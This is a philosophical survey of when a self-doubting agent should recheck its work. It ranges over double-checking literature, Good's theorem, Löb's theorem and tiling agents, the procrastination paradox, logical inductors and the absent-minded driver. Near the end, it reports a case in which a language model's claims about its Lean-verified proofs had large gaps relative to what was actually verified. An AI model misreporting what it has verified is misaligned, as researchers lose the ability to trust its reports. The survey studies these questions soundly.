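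Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that an agent with decent knowledge of its own beliefs can't rationally hold a confident belief while also thinking that it is reliably wrong about such matters. Roush replies that this combination violates the Principal Principle but not the axioms of probability, so an agent can be in that state and use her rule to get out of it. She points out that an agent that couldn't be in that state could never learn from the news that it was unreliable.

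The rule fails when changing the credence also changes whether the belief is true. Christensen's 2010 paper discusses a traveller who is reliably wrong about which way to turn, even when he tries to compensate, so he should suspend judgment. But if he also knows that the correct way is left whenever he suspends judgment, he cannot settle on any opinion.

The worst case is doubt about everything at once. Christensen imagines good evidence that he has taken a drug that makes people's beliefs wildly inaccurate on every subject, including how to cope with the drug. His answer to what it would then be rational to believe is "It beats me." Total doubt is paradoxical, because the agent would have to reach it by reasoning that it now distrusts. Some philosophers infer that it is impossible. But doubt comes in degrees, and Christensen says that the range of cases between local and total doubt is one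 of the main obstacles to stating an independence principle precisely. An overheated computer might first distrust its long additions, then its memory, and then the routine that reads the temperature log. No one has yet said exactly at what point it should stop relying on its own estimate of the extent of the damage.

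## Is it rational to keep checking what one already knows?

So far, an agent's only reasons to stop checking have been the resources a check takes and the risk that checking spoils the result. Bostrom's paperclip AI may give up nothing by doing a recount. Some philosophers think endless checking is a mistake even in such a case.

In *Checking Again*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2019) imagines someone who turns off the stove after breakfast and then worries about it at the front door. He looks at the dial, leaves, and wonders whether he misread it. He looks again, feels the burner, and asks a neighbour to check. When he starts to doubt the neighbour, he asks a friend. Each test gives him more evidence, so Friedman asks whether his checking is a mistake in reasoning as well as a waste of time.

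She describes his behaviour as a cycle. He starts with the question settled, which for Friedman means only that he believes an answer. Then he doubts that answer and reopens the question. He runs a test, reaches the same answer and settles the question again, until he doubts it again.

His evidence may get worse, stay level or improve as the cycles go on. If it gets worse, each look gives him a little more reason to think that the stove is on. He still keeps returning to the belief that it is off, so that belief eventually becomes unjustified. Friedman allows one exception, a "Zeno checker" whose evidence worsens by ever smaller amounts and never becomes bad enough. If his evidence stays level, he may be losing as much as he gains. Friedman mentions theories of compulsive checking on which people see that a switch is off but soon cannot properly recall it. Or the tests may be adding nothing,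 which soon happens if he only looks at the dial again and again.

The hardest case for her is the checker who keeps improving his evidence by running a good new test each time. He isn't obviously doing anything wrong.

### The case against the improving checker

In Friedman's argument, someone checking the stove must be trying to find out whether it is off. Walking over to it isn't enough, since one might only want to see whether the dial is dirty. Friedman argues that anyone who wonders about a question is suspending judgment about it, which is why it would be odd to say that one knows who won the 2016 election but wonders who won it. So the checker alternates between believing that the stove is off and suspending judgment about it, and needs justification for both.

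People sensibly double-check addresses and meeting times that they know, and Friedman infers that the same evidence can sometimes justify either believing something or suspending judgment about it. But she thinks some evidence is too strong to justify suspending judgment. If she has been chatting with Joe at a party and leaves the room to get snacks, she can't reasonably tell someone in the hall that she is agnostic about whether Joe is at the party. The improving checker's evidence eventually becomes this strong, and from then on he can't check again without unjustifiably suspending judgment.

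He may still accept new evidence. If his building's superintendent happens to call and tell him that the stove is off, he may listen and become more confident. Friedman says there is a serious epistemic reason against further checks, even when the checker knows that another test would improve his evidence, but she doesn't say that such checks are strictly forbidden.

For an embedded agent, the weak step is the claim that the evidence eventually becomes good enough. Evidence can improve with every check and still never reach a given level. Suppose that suspending judgment about the million clips is unjustified only once the chance of error is below one in a million. An agent whose counting program has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bug can recount forever without reaching that level. Friedman's improving checker would switch to a different test, such as weighing the pile, and this may work for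 a while. But the argument then holds only if the agent keeps finding new tests that don't all depend on the same faulty part, and an agent with a single processor may not be able to.

Friedman tentatively suggests that the limit is close to the point at which people know something and are fully aware that they know it. This makes the problem worse, because an agent that seriously doubts its own reasoning lacks that awareness and could count correctly a thousand times without reaching the limit.

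The argument also may not apply to an agent that works with credences. A recount was already worth making at the paperclip agent's original credence of 0.999, so the agent doesn't need to lower that credence first. Friedman thinks her argument would still work if we described the checker's doubt as a drop in credence, but this agent's credence doesn't drop.

### Checking beyond knowledge

Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that people can inquire without suspending judgment. In one example, Deming knows that she locked her door but goes back to try the handle, just to be sure. In another, Riley solves an algebra problem in an exam, comes to know that $x=15$, and then puts 15 back into the equation. Woodard thinks that both still know the answer while they check. Otherwise a careful student who went over her exam would lose knowledge that a classmate who ran out of time would keep.

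Deming gains certainty, and she may also come to know that she knows. Other checks make a belief more resilient, so new evidence is less likely to overturn it. Sam has a credence of 0.9 that he packed a bottle of sriracha on Monday, and looking in his bag on Thursday makes that credence more stable. A check that uses a different method can also guard against errors in the first one. Carla's research team knows from light microscopy that blood platelets contain structures called dense bodies, but it looks for them again with an electron microscope, which relies on a different physical process and so is open to different errors.

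An agent that doubts itself should care most about this last benefit. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, draws on Guido Melchior's view that the point of checking is to make a belief sensitive, meaning that one wouldn't hold it if it were false. He describes Florian, who has weighed out 24 grams of coffee beans and wonders whether his scale still works. Florian can test it with his backup scale, even though that one is less accurate, but not by reading "24" off the first scale and noting that the beans weigh 24 grams. Likewise, the paperclip agent might learn more from a cruder method of counting that doesn't share its program's code.

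None of the benefits of checking that Woodard describes requires the agent to stop at any particular point, since an agent that wants more certainty or resilience can nearly always get a little more. She calls knowledge a natural stopping point but not a mandatory one. She accepts that checking eventually becomes irrational, but leaves it to other work to explain why.

Weatherson thinks that looking into what one already knows is usually a mistake unless it brings some other worthwhile benefit. In an example from Jessica Brown, a surgeon knows which kidney to remove but consults the patient's notes before she operates, and a nurse explains that a mistake would be terrible. Weatherson imagines the surgeon going back to the notes for the seventeenth time in seventeen minutes. A mistake would be just as terrible as before, but this no longer excuses the delay. He thinks it isn't worthwhile to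 guard against having misread the notes sixteen times in a row.

This seems right for a surgeon, who has a patient on the table and other things to do, but an AI that cares only about its clips may judge the seventeenth look worthwhile. Weatherson also holds that the amount of evidence needed for knowledge depends partly on how hard it would be to get more. If so, an agent that can easily recount needs more evidence before it knows its total, which makes the problem worse.

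Haziza argues in *Inquiring and Making Sure* that double-checking can be rational even if the aim of inquiry is knowledge and the checker already has it, because it can be rational to pursue an aim one has already achieved. Beth, who promised to wake her roommate at seven, knocks on the door without knowing that the roommate woke up two minutes earlier. In the same way, someone who double-checks is making sure that she knows. On Haziza's definition, people make sure of something when they aren't yet sure of it, want it to be so, want to be sure of it for that reason, and act to bring about both.

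People can make sure something is done without checking whether it already is. Suppose the button on a car key locks the car 99.9% of the time and the driver can't tell whether it has worked. If the presses are independent, pressing it three times leaves a one-in-a-billion chance that the car is still unlocked. Bostrom's AI does much the same when it makes extra paperclips to be sure of *at least* one million, but if its goal is *exactly* one million, it has to find out how many it has made.

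Haziza uses "sure" for any strong state of belief, so someone who is 99.9% certain and wants to be more certain still counts as making sure. This explains why it can make sense for an agent to check what it already knows, but it sets no limit on checking, and an agent that wants complete certainty will never finish.

### Andrea and the pill

Woodard and Haziza argue that an agent is permitted to check, while Palmira, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, argues that an agent sometimes has a duty to. In the central example, Andrea remembers the price of every course of her dinner, adds them up in her head and gets $45. A trustworthy source then tells her that she has taken a pill that very probably makes her arithmetic unreliable without her noticing. In fact the pill hasn't worked and her total is correct.

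Most philosophers ask whether such news defeats Andrea's belief. Palmira thinks that it first of all gives her a duty to double-check the total, because checking is a reliable way to find the answer in situations like hers. Pills usually work, and if this one had worked, a check could show her that the bill was, say, $43. While she has this duty, she shouldn't treat the question as settled. Palmira also holds that anyone permitted to keep a belief is permitted to treat the question as settled, and concludes that Andrea isn't permitted to simply keep hers.

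Andrea can check the bill directly by using a calculator or asking the manager. She can also check indirectly, by having a doctor test for the pill's effects or by finding out whether her source is reliable about pills. A clean test result gives her no new evidence about the prices. Palmira argues that Friedman's limit therefore doesn't apply to indirect checking, because the limit depends on the checker gaining or losing evidence about the question itself. But Friedman's argument is about how well justified the checker is, and a clean test result does seem to make Andrea's belief in the $45 figure better justified.

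Palmira considers whether the duty can return after Andrea has checked. Suppose Andrea has already confirmed the total on paper, with a calculator and with the manager when she hears that the pill affects mental arithmetic. She has no new duty, because the news casts doubt on only a small part of her evidence. If the pill also affects how well people do written sums, use calculators and understand what others say about bills, the duty returns, and she should test the calculator and go over her written work. If she hears that every possible check is unreliable, checking again would be pointless, but Palmira sets this case aside as a form of global scepticism.

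In another example, fifty independent and trustworthy people tell Andrea one after another that she has taken the pill, and she checks after each warning. Each time she gets $45, she gains some evidence that she is reliable about the bill. Palmira thinks this evidence eventually offsets the warnings, so another warning is too weak to require a new check. This is plausible if her checks are good. The warnings can at most make her certain that she took the pill, while her results suggest that the pill didn't work.

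Palmira doesn't treat a check made with the *same* doubted faculty as a separate case. Suppose Andrea responds to the warnings only by redoing the sum in her head, and initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the pill has impaired her. If the pill would make her err at random, so that each repeated sum had only a one in ten chance of matching the first, two matching repeats would reduce the chance that she is impaired to about 8%. But if the pill would make her forget the same carry every time, her totals would match whether or not she was impaired, and the chance would stay at 90%.

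In the case of the forgotten carry, Palmira's own standard suggests that Andrea still has a duty to check after repeating the sum. The duty rests on checking being a reliable way to reach knowledge, and repeating the sum isn't one, so she hasn't yet fulfilled it. But if she counts her matching totals as evidence of reliability, she will wrongly conclude that the duty has lapsed, much like a pilot who judges her own record using reasoning that thin air may have impaired. Weatherson has a better rule for this case. He thinks that evidence of a mistake gives people reason to inquire again by a different method, without relying on their earlier reasoning, because repeating the same inquiry mostly catches slips in carrying it out. After that, they typically don't need to check again.

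When the duty lapses, Andrea may stop checking, but nothing in Palmira's account requires her to. The duty is also purely epistemic. Palmira says that if Andrea is late to collect a friend from the airport, she should leave, even though she still has an epistemic duty to check the bill. Of the four philosophers who write mainly about double-checking, only Friedman gives a reason against continuing, and she also sets aside practical drawbacks. An agent deciding what to do needs to weigh these epistemic reasons against everything else at stake.

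### When a check costs nothing

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Suppose an agent has to choose an act $a$ and can first make a free observation, which will have exactly one of several results $e$. The left side below is the most it can expect if it acts now, and the right side is what it can expect if it looks first:

$$\max_a\sum_e P(e)\,EU(a\mid e)\;\le\;\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e)$$

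Here $P(e)$ is the agent's credence that the result will be $e$, and $EU(a\mid e)$ is the expected utility of the act given that result. If the agent acts now, it has to pick one act for all the results. If it looks first, it can pick the best act for each result. It can't do worse by looking, because it can still pick the same act whatever the result.

Suppose Andrea is 80% sure the bill is $45 and thinks it is otherwise $43. She can get a free second opinion that is right 90% of the time, whichever total is correct. If she follows it, her chance of paying the right amount rises from 80% to 90%. If the second opinion is right only 70% of the time, it neither helps nor harms her, because she should pay $45 either way. Even after hearing "$43", she should still be about 63% sure of $45.

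Good's theorem therefore never gives an agent a reason to stop making free checks, since the next one is at worst pointless. Woodard notes that this won't persuade opponents of double-checking, because checks nearly always take some time or effort. She adds that some philosophers treat whatever an agent knows as having probability 1 when it makes a decision, in which case a check has no positive expected value. This argument isn't available to an agent with any self-doubt about its total.

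But the theorem relies on assumptions that such an agent can't be sure of. The right side of the inequality assumes that the agent will read the result correctly, revise its credences exactly as its old ones require, and then choose the best act. It also assumes that the agent keeps all its earlier evidence, and that looking doesn't change what the acts are worth. Unlike AIXI, an embedded agent may forget or miscalculate.

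The guarantee also depends on the agent's own estimates. Suppose the pill makes Andrea think the second opinion is right 90% of the time when it is really right only 70% of the time. She expects to improve her chance of paying the right amount from 80% to 90%, but by following the advice she reduces it to 70%. Forgetting can also leave her worse off. If she forgets a calculator's answer that is 99% reliable while redoing the sum in her head, she is left with an answer that is only 80% reliable. A program that overwrites its old total with each recount can lose evidence in the same way.

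A self-doubting agent can include these risks in its decision. Let $\varepsilon$ be its credence that it will mishandle the result of a check. Let $G$ be the average gain if it handles the result correctly and $L$ the average loss if it doesn't. A free check is then worth making only if

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,G>\varepsilon\,L$$

Once two counts of the million clips agree, further checking could gain the agent at most one cent, so $G$ is no more than that. If mishandling the third count would lead the agent to alter a correct pile, $L$ is the pile's full value of 10,000 dollars. Even though the third count is free, it is then worth making only if $\varepsilon$ is below about one in a million.

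This applies even to an AI that checks by pure thought, far from the clips, because a mistake in its thinking can still lead it to change the pile. It could remove the danger by making itself unable to touch the clips again, but further checks would then be worthless. Otherwise, it has a reason to keep checking only if it can reduce $\varepsilon$ about as fast as its remaining doubt shrinks.

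## Does Gödel's theorem give an agent reason to distrust its proofs?

An agent would have much less reason to check its work if it could prove that its reasoning never leads to a false result. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that many consistent formal systems can't prove even the weaker claim that they never contradict themselves. This doesn't by itself show that an agent that reasons by formal proof must always have some doubt about its proofs, and therefore a reason to recheck them.

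A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem covers a system $T$ if a computer program could list its axioms and if it contains enough arithmetic to encode statements about its own proofs as statements about numbers. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. Let $\Box\varphi$ be the arithmetical sentence that means "$T$ proves $\varphi$", let $\bot$ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and let $\vdash$ mean "proves". The system must also meet what logicians call the derivability conditions:

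- $T$ can confirm its own proofs: if $T\vdash\varphi$, then $T\vdash\Box\varphi$.
- $T$ can prove that its theorems combine by ordinary inference: $T\vdash\Box(\varphi\to\psi)\to(\Box\varphi\to\Box\psi)$.
- $T$ can prove that it can confirm its own proofs: $T\vdash\Box\varphi\to\Box\Box\varphi$.

Gödel's theorem is that if such a system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is the sentence $\neg\Box\bot$. In 1955, Martin Löb proved a more general result:

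$$\text{if } T\vdash\Box\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi$$

The sentence $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ means "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". Löb's theorem shows that $T$ can prove this sentence only when it can also prove $\varphi$ itself, so $T$ can't prove it for any $\varphi$ that $T$ can't settle. If $T$ could prove it for every $\varphi$, $T$ would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

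The proof uses a sentence $L$ equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$", or $\Box L\to\varphi$. Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. If $T$ proved $L$, it would also prove $\Box L$, and the two together give $\varphi$. The derivability conditions allow this argument to be formalized in $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box L\to\Box\varphi$. If $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, then it proves $\Box L\to\varphi$, which is equivalent to $L$. So $T$ proves $L$, and therefore $\varphi$. Gödel's theorem is the case where $\varphi$ is $\bot$, because "$T$ is consistent" is the same claim as $\Box\bot\to\bot$.

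Löb's theorem still applies in a bounded form to a physical agent, which only has room for proofs up to some length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states this version, due to Andrew Critch. Let $\varphi[k]$ be the claim that the paperclip agent's order number $k$ is correct, and let $\Box_k$ mean "$T$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols". If $T$ can prove, for all large $k$ at once, that $\Box_k\varphi[k]$ implies $\varphi[k]$, then it has a proof of $\varphi[k]$ within $k$ symbols for every $k$ above some threshold. The agent could then prove that each order past that threshold was correct without opening a box.

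### Handing over to a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, applies Löb's theorem to an agent that takes an action only if it can prove in $T$ that the action serves its goal. Suppose the paperclip agent wants to leave the night shift to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves "if $b$, then the goal is met", but it needs to prove that the goal will be met.

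If the agent knew which action the successor would take, it could look for the proof on its own. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want it to approve successors whose actions it can't foresee, since a successor it could fully predict would be no smarter than itself. The agent therefore has to infer, for every action the successor might take, that what $T$ proves about the action is true, and Löb's theorem blocks this inference. As a result, the agent can't approve an exact copy of itself, even if there is nothing wrong with either of them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

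Giving the first agent a stronger system only postpones the problem. The system $T+1$ is $T$ plus the principle that whatever $T$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T+1$ can approve a successor that uses $T$, but that successor can't approve another that uses $T$. Repeating the step gives $T+2$, $T+3$ and so on, and an agent that starts with $T+100$ can begin a chain of a hundred handovers. Starting with the union of all these systems doesn't remove the limit, because the agent would have to choose some particular $T+n$ for its successor, which allows only $n$ more handovers.

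The weaker systems also prove less. In one mathematical game, a player cuts the heads off a hydra that grows new ones by fixed rules, and the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any given height, but it can't prove the general statement that covers all heights. Adding the principle that Peano arithmetic proves only truths makes the general statement provable. A distant successor might therefore be unable to solve problems that the first agent could.

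Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found a way to avoid the countdown. They add a symbol $k$, which stands for an unknown whole number, and an axiom that if $k$ is positive, any claim the system proves is true once $k-1$ replaces $k$ in it. Each generation can then approve the next one for one step fewer than it had, but none can work out how many steps remain. If the original axioms are true of the whole numbers, the new system is consistent however large $k$ is. But it is hard to say what an agent using this system would take $k$ to be.

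### The button that nobody presses

Relaxing the restriction too far leads to endless postponement, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. In *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, they show that simple designs based on formal logic suffer from either this paradox or the Löbian obstacle.

A thought experiment involves an endless series of agents, one for each day, and a button that one of them has to press. The agent on day $i$ reasons in a system $T_i$, which proves that the next day's system $T_{i+1}$ is sound, meaning that everything $T_{i+1}$ proves is true. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

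On day 1, the agent reasons that the day-2 agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent does. It takes such proofs to be sound, so it concludes that someone will press the button after day 1 in either case, and it leaves the button alone. The same reasoning applies every day, so nobody ever presses the button.

Each of these systems proves something false, though none need be inconsistent. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* credits Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong with the general theorem that if every system in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra "numbers" larger than all of them. "Someone presses the button on day $n$" can be true in such a model if $n$ is one of the extra numbers, but no agent ever reaches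 that day. One series in *Tiling Agents* has the same defect. Its first system proves that ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory, contains a contradiction.

A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the agents' argument is a recursion without a base case. If the series has to end, because the universe is finite or the first agent sets a limit, then some agent will press the button. The commenter is right, and a deadline is the simplest such limit. But a series that ends is another countdown like the one from $T+100$, and each agent can rely on fewer successors than the one before.

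Unlike Bostrom's paperclip AI, which never stops checking, an agent with this kind of self-trust might never check at all. If it has to recount the clips at some point but has no deadline, and it relies on its later reasoning, it can prove that a later version of itself will do the recount. Each later version can prove the same thing and put off the recount again, so it may never happen.

### Would a proof of consistency help?

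Löb's theorem doesn't give an agent a reason to doubt a proof it has finished. Once the paperclip agent has proved in $T$ that its boxes hold a million clips, it can use that result without assuming that $T$'s proofs are reliable. If $\varphi$ is the sentence it proved, it can also prove that $T$ is reliable about $\varphi$, since $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ follows from $\varphi$. Löb's theorem limits what the agent can conclude from proofs it hasn't seen, such as those it will find tomorrow.

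The logician Torkel Franzén answered the worry about consistency in *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). Suppose $T$ could prove its own consistency. Someone who doubted $T$ would learn nothing from the proof, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, and someone who didn't doubt $T$ wouldn't need it. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out only a reassurance that would never have worked. Any system that meets Gödel's conditions and proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

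An agent that doubts a system's consistency can look for evidence outside the system. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that goes beyond it. His proof helps only those who find that induction at least as convincing as the axioms they doubt. Mathematicians have also used Peano's axioms for more than a century without finding a contradiction, and Gödel's theorem doesn't weaken that evidence.

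If the agent derives its total a second time in $T$, it is testing for slips, such as a miscopied digit or a misapplied rule, and the second derivation would probably expose one. If slips are independent, matching derivations soon make an undetected one very unlikely, just as matching recounts do. But if the axioms themselves are at fault, a second derivation can reach the same false theorem without any slip. No number of derivations is sure to reveal that the axioms contradict each other, because the contradiction may never show up in this particular sum. This risk may be too small to matter, though. If it is one in a trillion and the pile is worth 10,000 dollars, removing the risk would be worth at most a millionth of a cent.

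The agent can test the axioms in other ways, such as searching for a contradiction directly, deriving the total from fewer axioms, or weighing the boxes. To trust a proof of a sum, it only needs the axioms to be consistent. A system with basic arithmetic can always prove the correct total by calculating it, so it could prove a wrong one only by contradicting itself.

A consistent system can still prove that a program will eventually stop when it never will. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to it creates no contradiction. But the new system proves that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually succeed, which is false. An agent would therefore need more than a guarantee of consistency to rely on a theorem such as "this program will eventually stop."

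Results in this tradition usually depend on sentences or problems that refer to the reasoner. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) concludes that an AI system can't at once be accurate, trusted and as good at reasoning as humans on every problem. Its proofs use problems that call on the system itself, and it stresses that this is a worst-case result, so the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Adding up a list of box numbers isn't a self-referential problem of this kind, because the list doesn't refer to the agent.

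### Systems that vouch for themselves

Some systems can prove their own consistency because they are too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. The logician Dan Willard developed a family of them, described in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001). These systems take subtraction and division as basic operations and can't prove that every two numbers have a product, so they can't prove that the enormous numbers used in Gödel's argument exist. They can still prove that 1,000,000 divided by 100 is 10,000, which is the kind of fact the paperclip agent needs.

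Some of Willard's systems can prove that every two numbers have a sum, but they then prove their consistency only for a restricted style of proof, in which the reasoner can't prove a lemma and reuse it later. Willard argues from outside the systems that they are consistent, and assumes that the underlying arithmetic is true. Inside each system, the claim of consistency is an axiom that refers to the system itself. Franzén's point therefore applies here too, since an inconsistent system with the same axiom would "prove" its consistency just as easily.

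Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reflection, in which a system assigns probabilities to claims about its own probabilities, as a partial way around the Löbian obstacle. In the original 2013 version, which no computer could run, the system can be certain of its own probabilities to within any margin of error but not of their exact values.

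Logical inductors, the markets in sentences that Garrabrant and colleagues designed, are computable. Their self-trust theorem concerns a sentence $\varphi_n$, a threshold $p_n$ and some later day $f(n)$. Let $I_n$ be 1 if the inductor's price for $\varphi_n$ on that later day is clearly above $p_n$, and 0 if it is at or below $p_n$, with a gradual change in between. Let $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ be 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

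$$\mathbb{E}_n\bigl[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\,I_n\bigr]\;\gtrsim\;p_n\,\mathbb{E}_n[I_n]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day $n$, and $\gtrsim$ allows an error that vanishes as $n$ grows. Suppose the inductor expects $I_n$ to be 0.5 for a threshold of 80 cents, which amounts to a 50% chance that its later price will be clearly above 80 cents. It must then give a probability of at least about 40% to the claim that the price will be this high *and* the sentence is true. In other words, if it learned that it would later be more than 80% confident, it should be at least about 80% confident now.

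This result avoids Löb's theorem, since the inductor never concludes that a sentence is true just because it will later believe that sentence. Because $I_n$ changes gradually, the result also covers sentences that refer to their own prices. The result holds only in the long run, and it assumes that efficient programs can generate the sentences and thresholds and that the algorithm runs as written.

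Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if Peano arithmetic is consistent and the inductor learns from its theorems, then for any computable function $g$, the price of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than $g(n)$ symbols" approaches a dollar as $n$ increases, however fast $g$ grows. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below a dollar, as the price of any unprovable sentence does. But an embedded agent will only ever write down proofs of limited length, so it needs only the claim about bounded proofs, which it can become nearly sure of.

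### Trusting one's next decision

An agent also has to rely on its later decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The other agent may be its own later self. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

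Suppose that on Monday the paperclip agent can rewire itself so that it will ship the clips on Friday without a recount. An agent that chooses a complete policy in advance has no reason to do this, provided its utility depends only on how it behaves, not on how it is built. But as Demski and colleagues point out, such an agent doesn't really trust its later self, because it makes all its decisions in one calculation and leaves nothing to decide on Friday.

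Their more interesting theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time. They prove that it never strictly prefers to rewire itself if it meets five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification.* Each rewiring fixes the agent's response to one other observation and can't force further rewiring.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* Rewiring itself is worth exactly as much as only pretending to, if the agent would have responded the same way on Friday anyway.
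- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that Friday's best action, considered alone, also belongs to the best combination of actions for Monday and Friday.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that on Friday it will take the action with the highest expected utility, even if it doesn't yet know which action that is.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* The agent values "whatever Friday action belongs to the best combination" at least as highly as the best combination it could name.

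Demski and colleagues see the last assumption as a serious weakness. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also note that the agent has to reason about its own probabilities, which requires something like probabilistic reflection or logical induction.

For an agent that doubts itself, knowledge of the decision procedure is at least as hard to accept. If $\pi^*(o)$ is the action it takes after observation $o$, $u$ is its utility and $E_p$ is its expectation, the assumption is

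$$p\Bigl(\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_a E_p\bigl(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\bigr)\Bigr)=1$$

An agent that thinks a memory fault might make it choose badly on Friday would put this probability below 1. Demski and colleagues leave hardware out of the model by assuming it runs the software faithfully. Without that assumption, an agent may be right to bind itself in advance, just as a pilot may be right to write down before take-off what to do at each altitude. The theorem also doesn't discourage recounting, because a recount is an ordinary action that the agent can choose on Friday if it is worth the effort.

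An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the last assumption. The original proof uses that assumption only once, so it is easy to confirm that if the agent's estimate is too low by up to $\varepsilon$, the agent will prefer rewiring by at most $\varepsilon$. The follow-up then argues that if the agent learns from experience, the error averaged over time shrinks to zero. One version of the argument requires the probabilities of the agent's actions in different situations to be independent. Another requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions forever, though less and less often, so the paperclip agent would occasionally have to ship piles it hadn't counted. The follow-up shows no sign of peer review, and its longer proofs need more caution than the first step.

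Demski has since worked with Anson Berns on when one logical inductor can trust another. In *what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post, he says they did this mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8, which used the proof checker Lean to verify the results. He had not yet read the Lean proofs, or even the formal statements of the theorems. By working through the arguments himself, he had already found several large gaps between the model's claims and what Lean had verified, and he expected to find more. Lean checks that each step in a derivation is valid, but not that the theorem is the one its author meant to prove or that its assumptions fit the world.

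## What if the agent cannot remember whether it has checked?

Someone who reaches the last line of a long proof has to rely on memory for the first. René Descartes thought this was the weak point of deduction. In his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, written around 1628, he says that a long deduction depends on memory for its certainty. A person may have worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but they can't see how A relates to E unless they remember all four results. In Rule VII he advises running through the chain several times, until one can pass from first to last so quickly that "hardly any parts" are left to memory. In Rule XI he adds that memory is "perishable and weak", so repetition has to revive it.

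This is repeated checking with a sensible end. The reasoner stops on being able to take in the whole chain at once, and doesn't need to know how many times they have gone through it. (A Cartesian agent never needs this advice, but Descartes thought that people do. In Rule XII he describes memory as shapes stamped on a part of the body, as a seal stamps wax.)

The method suits a chain of four links, but nobody can take in a count of a million paperclips at once. An agent that counts them has to rely on its memory, and it may forget whether it has already recounted.

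### The absent-minded driver

An agent that forgets what it knew or did has imperfect recall. *Conditional Recall* (2025) divides perfect recall into three independent conditions: the agent never forgets what it did, never forgets what it knew, and can always tell its past, present and future apart. An agent that can't tell whether it has been in its present situation before fails the last condition.

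Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call this failure absentmindedness and illustrate it with a driver who sits in a bar planning his trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

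No fixed plan will get him home, because he will do the same thing at both intersections. If he plans to exit he gets 0, and if he plans to continue he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance at each intersection. If he continues with probability $p$, his expected payoff is

$$U(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

A fair coin gives him 1.25. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

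Choosing at random doesn't usually help an agent that maximises expected utility. Piccione and Rubinstein, following earlier work by Isbell, prove that without absentmindedness some fixed plan always does at least as well as any random one. This holds even if the agent has forgotten what it saw, as long as it still knows which decision it is facing.

### Second thoughts on the road

The driver knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, so he learns nothing new by reaching one, but he may still want to change his plan. In the version without a coin, he has decided to continue. At an intersection he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting has an expected value of 2, which is better than the motel. Then he realises that if he is the sort of driver who exits, he must be at the first intersection, where exiting would be a disaster. So he should continue, and the reasoning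 starts again.

The coin doesn't remove the problem. On the best plan, he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three. Over many trips, three fifths of the intersections he meets are first ones, so his credence that he is at the first should be 0.6. If he now chooses a new $p$ for this intersection and any later one, his expected payoff is

$$0.6\,(4p-3p^2)+0.4\,(4-3p)$$

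This is highest at $p=1/3$, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to his plan. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 from his original plan.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but they deny any paradox. They argue that at an intersection he can decide only what to do there. He will reason the same way at the other intersection, but he can't control it from here, so he should treat his behaviour there as fixed at $p=2/3$. He is at the first intersection with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Exiting now is therefore worth $0.4\times 4=1.6$. Continuing is worth an average of 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, for an expected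 value of $0.6\times 2+0.4\times 1=1.6$. Since these are equal, he has no reason to depart from his plan, and $p=2/3$ is the only plan that passes this test.

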